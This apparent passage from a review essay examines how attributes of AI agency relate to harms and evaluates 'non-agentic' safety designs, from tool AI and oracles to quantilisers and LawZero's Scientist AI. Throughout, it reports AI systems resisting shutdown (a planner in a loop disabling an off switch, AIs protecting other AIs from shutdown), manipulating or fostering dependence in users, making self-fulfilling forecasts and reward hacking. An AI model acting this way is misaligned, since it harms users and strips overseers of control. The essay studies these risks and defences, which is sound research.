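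Chan and colleagues note that many of the harms people attribute to social media don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. But a recommender trained with reinforcement learning to increase viewing over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want or believe. Suppose one video holds a user for 10 minutes today and leaves tomorrow's viewing at 10 minutes, while another holds them for only 8 today but hooks them on a series, which raises tomorrow's viewing to 14. A system trained only on today's viewing picks the first video, while one trained on both days picks the second because it brings in 22 minutes instead of 20. Planning can make the harm worse, but a system that shows whatever is most gripping right now may still keep people up too late.

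Crook admits that the evidence for the remaining condition, which concerns whether users recognise the system as an agent, is only suggestive. A better test would be to tell some users that their feed is chosen by a system trained to keep them watching, and see whether they then watch less. A drop in viewing would support Crook's tentative proposal that the law should require such notices. If users kept watching as much as before, the recommender's flexibility and goal-directedness might still explain the harm, but its failure to look like an agent would not.

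So the case meets the first three conditions reasonably well, at least for users who regret how much they watch, but it's unclear whether it meets the fourth. None of the four conditions requires the system to know what it is or that it has users.

### Handing over decisions

People can also give AI systems power that the systems never sought. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls one way this happens "accumulated delegation". Each choice to rely on an AI may be sensible, but together these choices can weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions and change course. The result counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

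Chan and colleagues discuss several harms that are systemic (affecting a whole society) or delayed (appearing long after their cause). They link only some of these harms to specific attributes, so some of the links here are inferences from their descriptions.

- Evidence suggests that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each price is a minor decision, and the harm comes from the total. This needs goal-directedness and some directness of impact, but little long-term planning.
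- Groups may hand over important public functions, such as setting tax policy, all at once or bit by bit. This depends on underspecification and directness of impact, because people hand over such work to systems that don't need detailed instructions or constant help. Long-term planning makes it worse, since nobody can understand a long plan by examining one decision.
- Power may become more concentrated among what Chan and colleagues call the "coding elite", which includes software developers, technology executives and investors. The same attributes are at work, but here the systems' owners gain the power that other people lose.

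Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, also depends on goal-directedness. In one example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Similar behavior by a system in finance or health care could do serious harm.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why a gradual handover might be hard to reverse. Economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and taxes on its profits provided most government revenue, other governments might also become less responsive. Companies that kept close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, which could use their lobbying power to resist rules requiring such oversight.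 Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without AI systems coordinating or seeking power, even if each system did exactly what it was asked to do.

The handover has begun on a small scale, though mostly in private life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Some users asked for every word of their romantic messages, apparently sent them as written, and came back for the next instruction. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms.

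That last finding matters because developers train models on people's ratings. A model could learn to encourage dependence because users like it, without having influence as a goal. However, the study mostly measured the potential for harm. It can't establish what happened to users afterwards, and it doesn't show that society as a whole is losing control.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how an AI that only gives advice could gain influence. Let ε be the share of decisions on which a person does what the AI advises. After each round of advice it becomes

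(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the advice builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice more than half the time after nine rounds, and ε levels off at two-thirds.

Oberman then asks when an advisor rewarded for approval in each round would do better by building up reliance first. In one worked example, the best strategy builds reliance first in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A longer planning horizon can therefore lead an advisor to cultivate dependence instead of just answering. In the model, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. This leaves out the person who hears "turn left", guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route. People like that may keep more control.

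Relying on an assistant isn't always a loss. Oberman describes a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions and after a year can't find the way alone. Sharma and colleagues wouldn't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. In their example, someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. Their view seems better for judging a single person's choices, while Oberman's is more useful for asking whether people could go back to making a decision themselves if they needed to.

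The likelihood of the large-scale version depends heavily on whether people would notice and intervene. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons why people might fail to interrupt it, but these rest on incentives and historical parallels rather than tested forecasts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that small losses of control may go undetected until people have given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, which would at least show whether the handover was under way.

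### Harms against attributes

In the table below, "needed" means the harm would not happen in its usual form without at least some of the attribute. "Aggravating" means the attribute can make the harm more likely or more severe, even if it sometimes helps prevent it, as adaptability may when an agent recovers from its own mistakes. Power-seeking here means the kind that a system works out for itself and that has some downside. Affordances include influence on people, so a system that only gives advice has some. The entries are judgements based on the arguments and evidence so far, and few rest on experiments that varied a single attribute.

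Situational awareness matters only for power-seeking, and no single attribute of agency is needed for all five harms. Misuse requires only that the system be capable, and capability is not an attribute of agency.

| Attribute | Power-seeking | Misuse | Accidents | Compulsive use | Handing over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | needed | needed | aggravating | aggravating | needed |
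| Goal-directedness | needed | aggravating | aggravating | needed | aggravating |
| Planning | needed | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating |
| Adaptability | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating |
| Generality | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating | irrelevant | aggravating |
| Situational awareness | needed | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant | irrelevant |
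| Coherence | needed | aggravating | irrelevant | aggravating | irrelevant |
| Scope of goals | needed | irrelevant | irrelevant | aggravating | aggravating |
| Memory | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating | aggravating |
| Affordances | needed | aggravating | needed | needed | needed |
| Autonomy | needed | aggravating | needed | aggravating | aggravating |

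## What do tool, oracle and service designs leave in place?

Power-seeking requires several attributes of agency at once, so a developer might hope to make an AI safe by leaving one out. Researchers proposed such designs years before anyone built an agent around a language model. They often called a design "not an agent" without listing the attributes it lacked, so it is hard to tell which harms the design prevents.

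### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI agents and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. His model for a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only displays it, with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought nearly all software keeps calculating and acting separate, so programmers could build a superhuman planner and leave out the part that acts.

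Such a tool has almost no autonomy, because nothing happens until a person acts on its plan, and its only affordance is displaying output. But it plans as well as the agent does. It may also have as much situational awareness, if it needs a model of itself and its users to predict the effects of its plans.

The best argument for tool AI is that a person can spot a bad plan before anything happens. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and produces two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases. An agent that scored the first plan higher would carry it out, but anyone reading both would reject it. Karnofsky also answered the worry that a planner might do harm while gathering information. He argued that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more if that would help.

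Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. The only explanation the chess computer Deep Blue could give for a move was a tree of billions of continuations. A planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could check that the protein would fold as predicted. Developers would then want the planner to make its plans understandable, which would require it to choose among explanations by what they lead the user to believe. The planner would then be choosing its output for its effect on a person.

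Yudkowsky borrows an example from a reader in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. A program that scores its answers by whether their predictions come true could count this as a success.

The example only works if the program chooses its words based on their results. Google Maps doesn't do this, because it displays every route in the same format. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the related point that an AI can look for the advice that would work best if the client followed it, without also looking for the wording most likely to make the client follow it.

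Planning and display are hard to separate in a language model because the same network produces the plan and the words, with no separately programmed step for each. Training on people's ratings also rewards words that people like. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to some potentially disempowering conversations, which suggests that this training can reward responses that are bad for users.

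### A planner in a loop

In an email exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the programmer Jaan Tallinn had already asked whether anyone could turn the planner into an agent by adding a "main loop", a short program that repeatedly queries the planner for the best action towards some goal and carries it out. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person.

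A planner can become part of an agent without being changed. Suppose someone asks a planner how the system in the off-switch example could earn the most units over thirty days. Disabling the switch earns more than complying, so the planner displays "disable the switch". A person who reads this can refuse to do it, but a loop that automatically executes the planner's output will disable the switch. Together, the planner and the loop resist shutdown, even though the planner doesn't have the goal of earning units and the loop is a few lines of code.

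Scaffolding does the same thing for a language model, so whether a planner is a "tool" depends on how people have deployed it.

Karnofsky thought that hooking Google Maps up to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies have since built driverless cars and coding agents, under stronger economic pressure than his remark suggests. Still, the loop is easier to oversee than a goal that a network picked up in training. Someone has to write the loop and grant it permissions, which gives a company or a regulator a chance to intervene, and anyone can read the goal it contains.

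Even without a loop, the planner would help its user do whatever the user wanted. Karnofsky agreed that this would make it enormously dangerous. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about a program taking over the world.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea, and Karnofsky criticised the paper for assuming that an oracle is an "agent trapped in a box". On that assumption, the design removes nearly all of the agent's affordances but leaves everything else about the agent in place. The remaining affordance, answering questions, is important because answers influence the people who read them.

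*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) deliberately assumes a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and it would then get the highest possible reward, so it gives that answer.

One remedy is to let the oracle choose only from a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. If nothing on the list could lead to the oracle's release, its goals don't matter. This is the best argument for the design, and few other proposals have a similar advantage.

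The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several oracles. Two oracles that can each choose from 32 answers can produce 1,024 combinations, and some combinations might be dangerous even if every answer is harmless on its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to check and reward the first oracle's answer before they run the second.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A short, harmless-looking answer can still change the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes *p*, the true probability becomes

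*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The second term is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true if the newspaper publishes them. The bank's customers would much prefer the 10 percent forecast, but an oracle that aims only to be right has no reason to choose it over the other two.

The usual ways of rewarding forecasters can make this worse. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best score on average, as long as their forecasts don't affect events. The quadratic rule, for example, takes twice the probability that the forecast gave to what happened and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. In the bank example, the accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both score 0.82 on average, and the accurate forecast of 60 percent scores 0.52. A forecast of 100 percent is slightly wrong, because publishing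 it makes a run only about 95 percent likely, but it scores 0.89 because the outcome is more predictable. An oracle that chose forecasts by their expected score would therefore announce that a bank run was certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast over an accurate one. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to an accurate one, but they show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions.

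An oracle would do these things only if it chose its answers for their effects. A network that learns to predict past events can't influence them, so its training never rewards influence. This is a good defence of systems trained only on historical data. But *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes ways such behaviour could still arise. A model might learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, or might start to exploit its influence once it is in use and knows it has some.

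### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other remedy is a "counterfactual oracle", which works as follows:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle answers. With some small probability, a random event hides the answer from everyone.
3. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
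4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen in that case. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies disappears. The oracle may still plan, understand its situation and be capable of persuasion, but it has no incentive to influence how readers react. This assumes that the oracle's own goal is the reward its developers designed, and that it can't deceive the automatic system.

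The drawback is that the forecast may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, the ideal counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company then earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

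The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples. Some questions are expensive too, such as whether a medical treatment would work, because people have to be willing to test the treatment even when they never see the forecast.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that anyone who reads the answer knows its premise is false. A founder who asks whether her start-up will succeed wants to know what will happen after she and her investors read the forecast. This is a serious limitation for questions about people's reactions, but an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. We then need to know what would happen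 if nobody heard the warning.

Two other remedies still let people read the oracle's answer. Heitzig, writing with the newer Scientist AI design in mind, wants the oracle to report a range of probabilities set by a fixed rule. The answer still influences people, but the oracle no longer chooses among several self-fulfilling forecasts.

Hudson considers an oracle that forecasts the outcome of each action a user might take. Suppose the user wants a project to succeed, and it would succeed with probability 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B. A common rule scores the oracle by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the oracle forecasts both actions accurately, the user picks A and the oracle scores −0.69 on average. If it instead gives A a 0.2 probability of success, the user picks B, and the oracle's accurate forecast for B scores −0.56 on average. The oracle scores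 higher by misreporting A because B's outcome is more predictable. Hudson's remedy is to use two oracles and reward each for beating the other. A more predictable outcome helps both equally, so neither gains by steering the user. Hudson proves that this leads the user to the best action, but the main proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities.

### Rewarding only short-term results

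Myopic training rewards a system only for the immediate result of each action or answer. If it works, the system plans less far ahead and its goals no longer cover the later future. The case for it is that much power-seeking depends on such long-term goals and planning, as in the off-switch example. It can also remove the reason to cultivate a user's reliance, which helped Oberman's advisor only in longer sessions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's short-list oracle also needs this restriction, because an oracle that sought reward over many questions could spread a dangerous message across many harmless answers.

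Myopia doesn't prevent harm that a single answer can cause. The bank-run forecast can do damage even if the system that makes it never plans ahead, and most kinds of misuse and accident don't require the system to plan ahead either.

A system rewarded for one answer at a time might still come to favour some longer-term outcome if doing so led to the same answers in training. Researchers can test for this by experiment. Selection can also cover a longer period than the reward. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of an assistant, rewards each one only for its current answer, and keeps the version that has the most users after a year. That choice favours assistants that people come to depend on, even though no single reward did. Hudson mentions this kind of selection, and competition between companies, as ways that systems could end up manipulating people through their forecasts.

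Many useful tasks, such as running a business, also require attention to distant results. A person can supply this foresight by rewarding each step according to where it seems to lead. But this limits the system to steps whose value the person can recognise, and it rewards steps that look promising even when they aren't.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that pursues its goal less aggressively than a maximiser. Taylor's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an AI that has to make money on the stock market and has no goal of avoiding a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions careful people would take, weighted by how often they would take each one. It then picks at random from the highest-scoring part of that distribution, whereas a maximiser picks whichever available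 action scores highest.

Suppose there are 1,000 trading plans, and careful traders would choose each of them equally often. One plan would crash the market, and it also has the highest expected profit.

- The traders choose it with probability 1 in 1,000.
- A maximiser chooses it every time.
- A quantiliser that samples from the top 10 percent ranks the plans by profit, keeps the best 100 and picks one at random. It chooses the disastrous plan with probability 1 in 100.

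The disaster is ten times as likely as with the traders, which is the largest increase possible. If the traders choose an action with probability *D*, a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction *q* chooses it with probability at most *D*/*q*. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are bad. If 5 of the 1,000 are bad, the quantiliser picks a bad one at most 5 percent of the time. But if 100 are bad and they are also the 100 most profitable, it always picks a bad one. The guarantee is useful only if bad actions are much rarer than *q* in the trusted distribution.

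*when to use quantilization* gives the best argument for the design, which is a result that Taylor proved. If we don't let any action become more than, say, ten times as likely as it is in the trusted distribution, quantilising achieves the highest expected score of any method within that limit.

A quantiliser can have every attribute of agency. It may plan years ahead, understand its situation and act without supervision. The design only limits how far pursuing a goal can move its behaviour away from what the trusted people would do.

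That limit is weaker when the system runs in a loop and chooses one action at a time. Suppose some harm requires three unusual steps in a row, and the traders take each step 1 percent of the time, independently. They take all three with probability 1 in a million. A quantiliser that samples whole plans raises this to at most 1 in 100,000. If it samples each step separately, it could take each one 10 percent of the time, and all three with probability 1 in 1,000.

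Quantilisation also limits what the system can achieve. If one human attempt in a million would solve some hard problem, sampling from the top 10 percent succeeds at most once in 100,000 tries. To succeed reliably, the system would have to sample from the top millionth, and then a bad action could be up to a million times as likely as it is among human attempts.

### Services that add up to an agent

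Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* questions the assumption that very capable AI will be a single mind with goals. It describes an alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, in which people develop many systems that each perform some task, including the task of developing new services. The collection can become as general as people want. Agents are one kind of product within it, but they don't have to drive progress. The design makes each part less general and narrows its goals, while the whole remains general.

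The best case for this is that a system can be superhuman at a task without having any wider goal. Drexler's example is translation, which benefits from broad knowledge of the world but gives the translator no reason to change the world. People can also compare the outputs of competing services and decide for themselves what to do with them. Drexler doesn't claim that this is safe by default, and he warns that services could help criminals, make products more addictive and make it easier to build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later remark by Drexler that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

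A harder problem is that a group can act in ways that most of its members would reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that some groups are agents in their own right, discuss a voting puzzle that shows how. Suppose a company will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable, and three services review it. The first rates it as both, the second as safe but unprofitable, and the third as profitable but unsafe. A program that takes a majority vote on each question finds the product safe and profitable and launches it, although two of the three services would have rejected it.

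A group of services can similarly act on a goal that none of them has. Suppose a shop connects a service that forecasts sales, one that designs promotions and one that buys advertising. A program passes results between them and looks for whatever raises future revenue. When the owner decides to close the shop in the spring, the forecasting service predicts that revenue will fall to zero, the promotions service suggests a campaign against the closure, and the advertising service pays for it. No single service aims to keep the shop open, but the combination passes Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent because it would behave differently if advertising stopped affecting revenue.

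This is a thought experiment, and many collections of services would never behave this way. Drexler argues that a system of many agents has a different structure from a single agent and need not maximise any utility function. Parts that compete for the same budget may well work against each other. The shop's services form an agent because a program connects them and searches for what raises revenue. An owner who had to approve each campaign would have stopped this one. So the safety of a service design depends on who controls the connections between services. Drexler writes in his report that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study.

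### Which proposals failed because "non-agentic" was vague?

| Proposal | What it removes | What it leaves | How danger can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | autonomy, most affordances | planning, influence on the user | a loop, misuse, explanations chosen for their effect |
| Oracle | most affordances | goals, planning, influence on readers | manipulative or self-fulfilling answers |
| Unread-answer oracle | a stake in readers' reactions | planning, situational awareness | the oracle's own goal differs from its reward |
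| Short-term reward | long planning horizon, scope of goals in time | affordances, autonomy | harm within one step, selection over longer periods |
| Quantilisation | the strongest pursuit of a goal | every attribute, within limits | a poor trusted distribution, sampling step by step |
| Services | generality and scope of each part | generality of the whole | connections between the parts |

Tool AI is the clearest example of a proposal that fails because it is vague. "Not an agent" meant that the software didn't carry out its own plans, but Karnofsky also took it to mean that the software had no reason to mislead anyone, which needs a separate argument. The original oracle proposal has a similar weakness, because "only answers questions" describes a system's output and not the process that selects it. Comprehensive AI Services defines the parts of a system more carefully, but it leaves open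 when a collection of parts counts as an agent.

The limits in quantilisation and short-term reward are fairly precise and don't depend on what the word "agent" means, but both designs have other problems. Quantilisation reduces performance on the tasks where people most want superhuman help, and nobody can guarantee that rewarding short-term results produces a system with short-term goals. The unread-answer oracle works as its designers claim if its assumptions hold. Its main drawback is limited usefulness, since people often want to know what will happen after they have read the answer.

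## Does the Scientist AI design show that removing one attribute is enough?

The Scientist AI is a design for a system that predicts and explains the world without preferring any outcome. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, proposed it with colleagues in 2025. That June he launched LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and his colleagues divide agency into parts and say which one they want to remove.

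### The three pillars

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three "pillars" of agency, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances range from a chess-playing robot's moves to the emails and code that a language model with internet access can send and run.
- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. More exactly, a goal-directed system "breaks an a priori symmetry" by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing.
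- Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

They credit earlier schemes by the AI researcher David Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark. *Scientist AI*, a published set of notes on a talk, gives Krueger's version from a 2024 conference, in which the three attributes were intelligence, affordances and "self", meaning internal goals. Any two were supposed to be safe together, but all three were supposed to be dangerous.

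Bengio and colleagues similarly claim that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so eliminating any one would "mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". But a real design is more likely to weaken a pillar than to eliminate it. If each pillar scores 0.9 and we treat the scores as independent probabilities, their product is 0.73. Lowering goal-directedness to 0.05 reduces the product to 0.04, and also lowering affordances to 0.2 reduces it to 0.009.

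Bengio and colleagues want the design to both remove goal-directedness and restrict the system's actions to computing probabilities, because they think safety needs redundancy. So even if the Scientist AI were perfectly safe, that wouldn't show that removing one pillar is enough. That claim has also become milder. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write only that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the associated risks.

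### Why a model of human text imitates agents

People write to persuade, to entertain or to get something done, so a model that predicts their text well must learn how people pursue goals through language. Fornasiere and colleagues don't consider such a model goal-directed as long as it only predicts. But developers usually sample from its predictions and use the samples as output. If the prompt is the start of a letter from an employee desperate to keep a job, the model will probably continue with more pleading. If scaffolding carries out the model's output, its imitation of a person with a goal becomes action towards that goal. Reinforcement learning can add further goals.

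Bengio suspects that imitation of humans already explains some bad behaviour by AI systems. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he mentioned AI systems that had disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He found this hard to explain as a way of earning reward, whereas humans often protect others like themselves. This evidence is suggestive at best, because training on tasks that several AI systems share might produce the same behaviour.

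### Contextualisation

The design's remedy is to change the training data. Contextualisation turns a claim into a record of who made it, with details such as the date and source, which LawZero calls a communication act. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote something to that effect. Only direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements appear in a separate factual form. The system learns to explain why somebody wrote the employee's letter instead of learning to continue it.

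If the internet fills up with posts saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them becomes more likely to repeat the claim. A system trained on contextualised data can compare how likely the posts would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. If members of a flat-Earth society would post the same thing either way, a million posts leave the odds unchanged. But one report from a surveyor who gets the shape right nine times out of ten multiplies the odds of whatever she reports by nine.

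Most subjects have few direct measurements, so the system also needs to learn about facts from what people say. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires that whenever somebody makes a claim, the system consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why they made it. If a doctor writes that a drug works, the drug may work, or its maker may have paid the doctor. The system gives each explanation a probability according to how well it accounts for all the data. A user can then ask about the drug in the factual form, and should get the probability that it works rather than a prediction of what a doctor would say.

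The design relies on the factual form, "X is true", keeping its meaning in subjects where the system has rarely seen it. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption, reasoning that a single fact can explain what many unconnected people say, so the most compact explanation of the data should include it. The argument is convincing for the boiling point of a liquid but less so for what voters want, where "this is what people usually say" may explain the data almost as well. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether they change appropriately between "X is true" and "someone said X".

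The Scientist AI paper also acknowledges that the design only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally. The system might hold beliefs that it can't put into words, and no question would reveal them.

### Consequence invariance

Contextualisation is meant to stop the system from picking up goals by imitation. But a system could also learn to make its predictions come true, as in the bank-run example.

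Consequence invariance is the rule that nothing in training may depend on what a prediction causes. Developers may train the system on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but they may not reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, or even choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy in use. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for future accuracy might benefit from making the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

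The system can still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, developers ask it how likely an event would be if it output each of several different numbers. They never reward it for choosing the number with the best result. But Fornasiere and colleagues say ensuring accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

Bengio and colleagues also define the rule mathematically, using symmetry. If two possible futures differ only in ways that the system's starting assumptions treat alike, swapping them shouldn't change its predictions. In their example, a marker moves along a number line one step at a time. The system forecasts the probability that the next step will be to the right, and any forecast between 25 and 75 percent becomes the actual probability.

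A system could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of a step to the right whenever the marker is left of 5, and a 25 percent chance whenever it is right of 5. All of these forecasts would be accurate. The symmetry rules out this strategy because the line looks the same in a mirror. If the system forecasts a 75 percent chance of a step to the right at position 3, it must forecast a 75 percent chance of a step to the left at position −3, but steering to 5 requires a step to the right to be more likely at both positions.

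However, a system that steered the marker to 0 would pass, because forecasting steps to the right on the left side and steps to the left on the right side treats the two sides alike. The rule therefore allows a preference for 0 over everything else, although it excludes one for 5 over −5. Bengio and colleagues point this out, and add that the protection depends on how many symmetries a real situation has, which they don't analyse.

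The Scientist AI design doesn't assume that a half-trained system will obey the symmetry, because the system's errors could favour one future over another by chance. It requires only that the training process treat such futures alike. A preference could therefore still arise by accident, and the safety argument is meant to show that a dangerous one is very unlikely.

### A generator and a neutral estimator

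A system that only outputs probabilities can't come up with a hypothesis, so the design has two components. A generator (the "Explainer" in the 2026 safety paper) proposes explanations and lines of argument, and an estimator (the "Predictor") judges how probable each statement is. For a mathematical conjecture, the generator might sketch a proof and the estimator would judge each step.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them fairly. Separating the two makes the problem smaller, but the design then relies heavily on the estimator, particularly if the generator becomes good at finding arguments that the estimator misjudges.

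The estimator also serves as a guardrail. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the estimator gives a probability of 55 percent. Before the user sees this answer, the scaffolding uses the estimator to compare the probability of some specified harm with and without its release. If releasing the answer gives a 30 percent chance of harm, the scaffolding withholds the answer.

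### What the 2026 safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the chance of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with the guardrail in place. Such harms include an escape from human oversight and a large concentration of resources. The increase is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the harm happens to the probability that it doesn't.

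The argument then goes as follows:

1. Sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in each band do about equally well on the training objective.
2. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
3. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band.
4. At any point in training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* × *R*.

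The proof takes only a few lines. Within each band the probability is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a billion. If *C* were a trillion, the limit would be 1, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

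*R* should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is 100 healthy users becoming severely ill. The guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user, which is 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

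Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor with one mistaken belief, say that slowly isolating people from their friends does no harm, might make all 10,000 errors together. If one predictor in a hundred had that belief, *R* would be nearer to 0.01. They warn in the appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the training objective hardly penalises the harmful errors.

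Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small *C*. Training doesn't reward what an answer causes, so it doesn't directly favour the dangerous predictors in a band. It could still favour them indirectly. A network may learn a general planning procedure in order to predict people who plan, and networks with such a procedure might be dangerous more often than others that do equally well on the objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors that training doesn't reward. This makes a small *C* plausible but doesn't provide an estimate of it.

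Nobody can calculate either quantity directly. Almost no random networks predict well, so sampling them is a poor way to learn about the bands that matter at the end of training. Researchers could refute the claim that *R* is small by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors, but a search that found none wouldn't confirm it.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions, so the guardrail's assessment of each answer would be honest. But many answers that are acceptable one by one could still cause serious harm together. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to raise the log-odds of harm by at most 0.1, and each raises them by 0.05. If the effects accumulate, 200 answers raise the log-odds by 10, which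 turns a chance of 1 in 10,000 into about 69 percent. The argument therefore holds only if the guardrail is safe over the system's whole period of use. A fixed limit on total risk, shared among all the answers, might help ensure this.

### What the argument excludes

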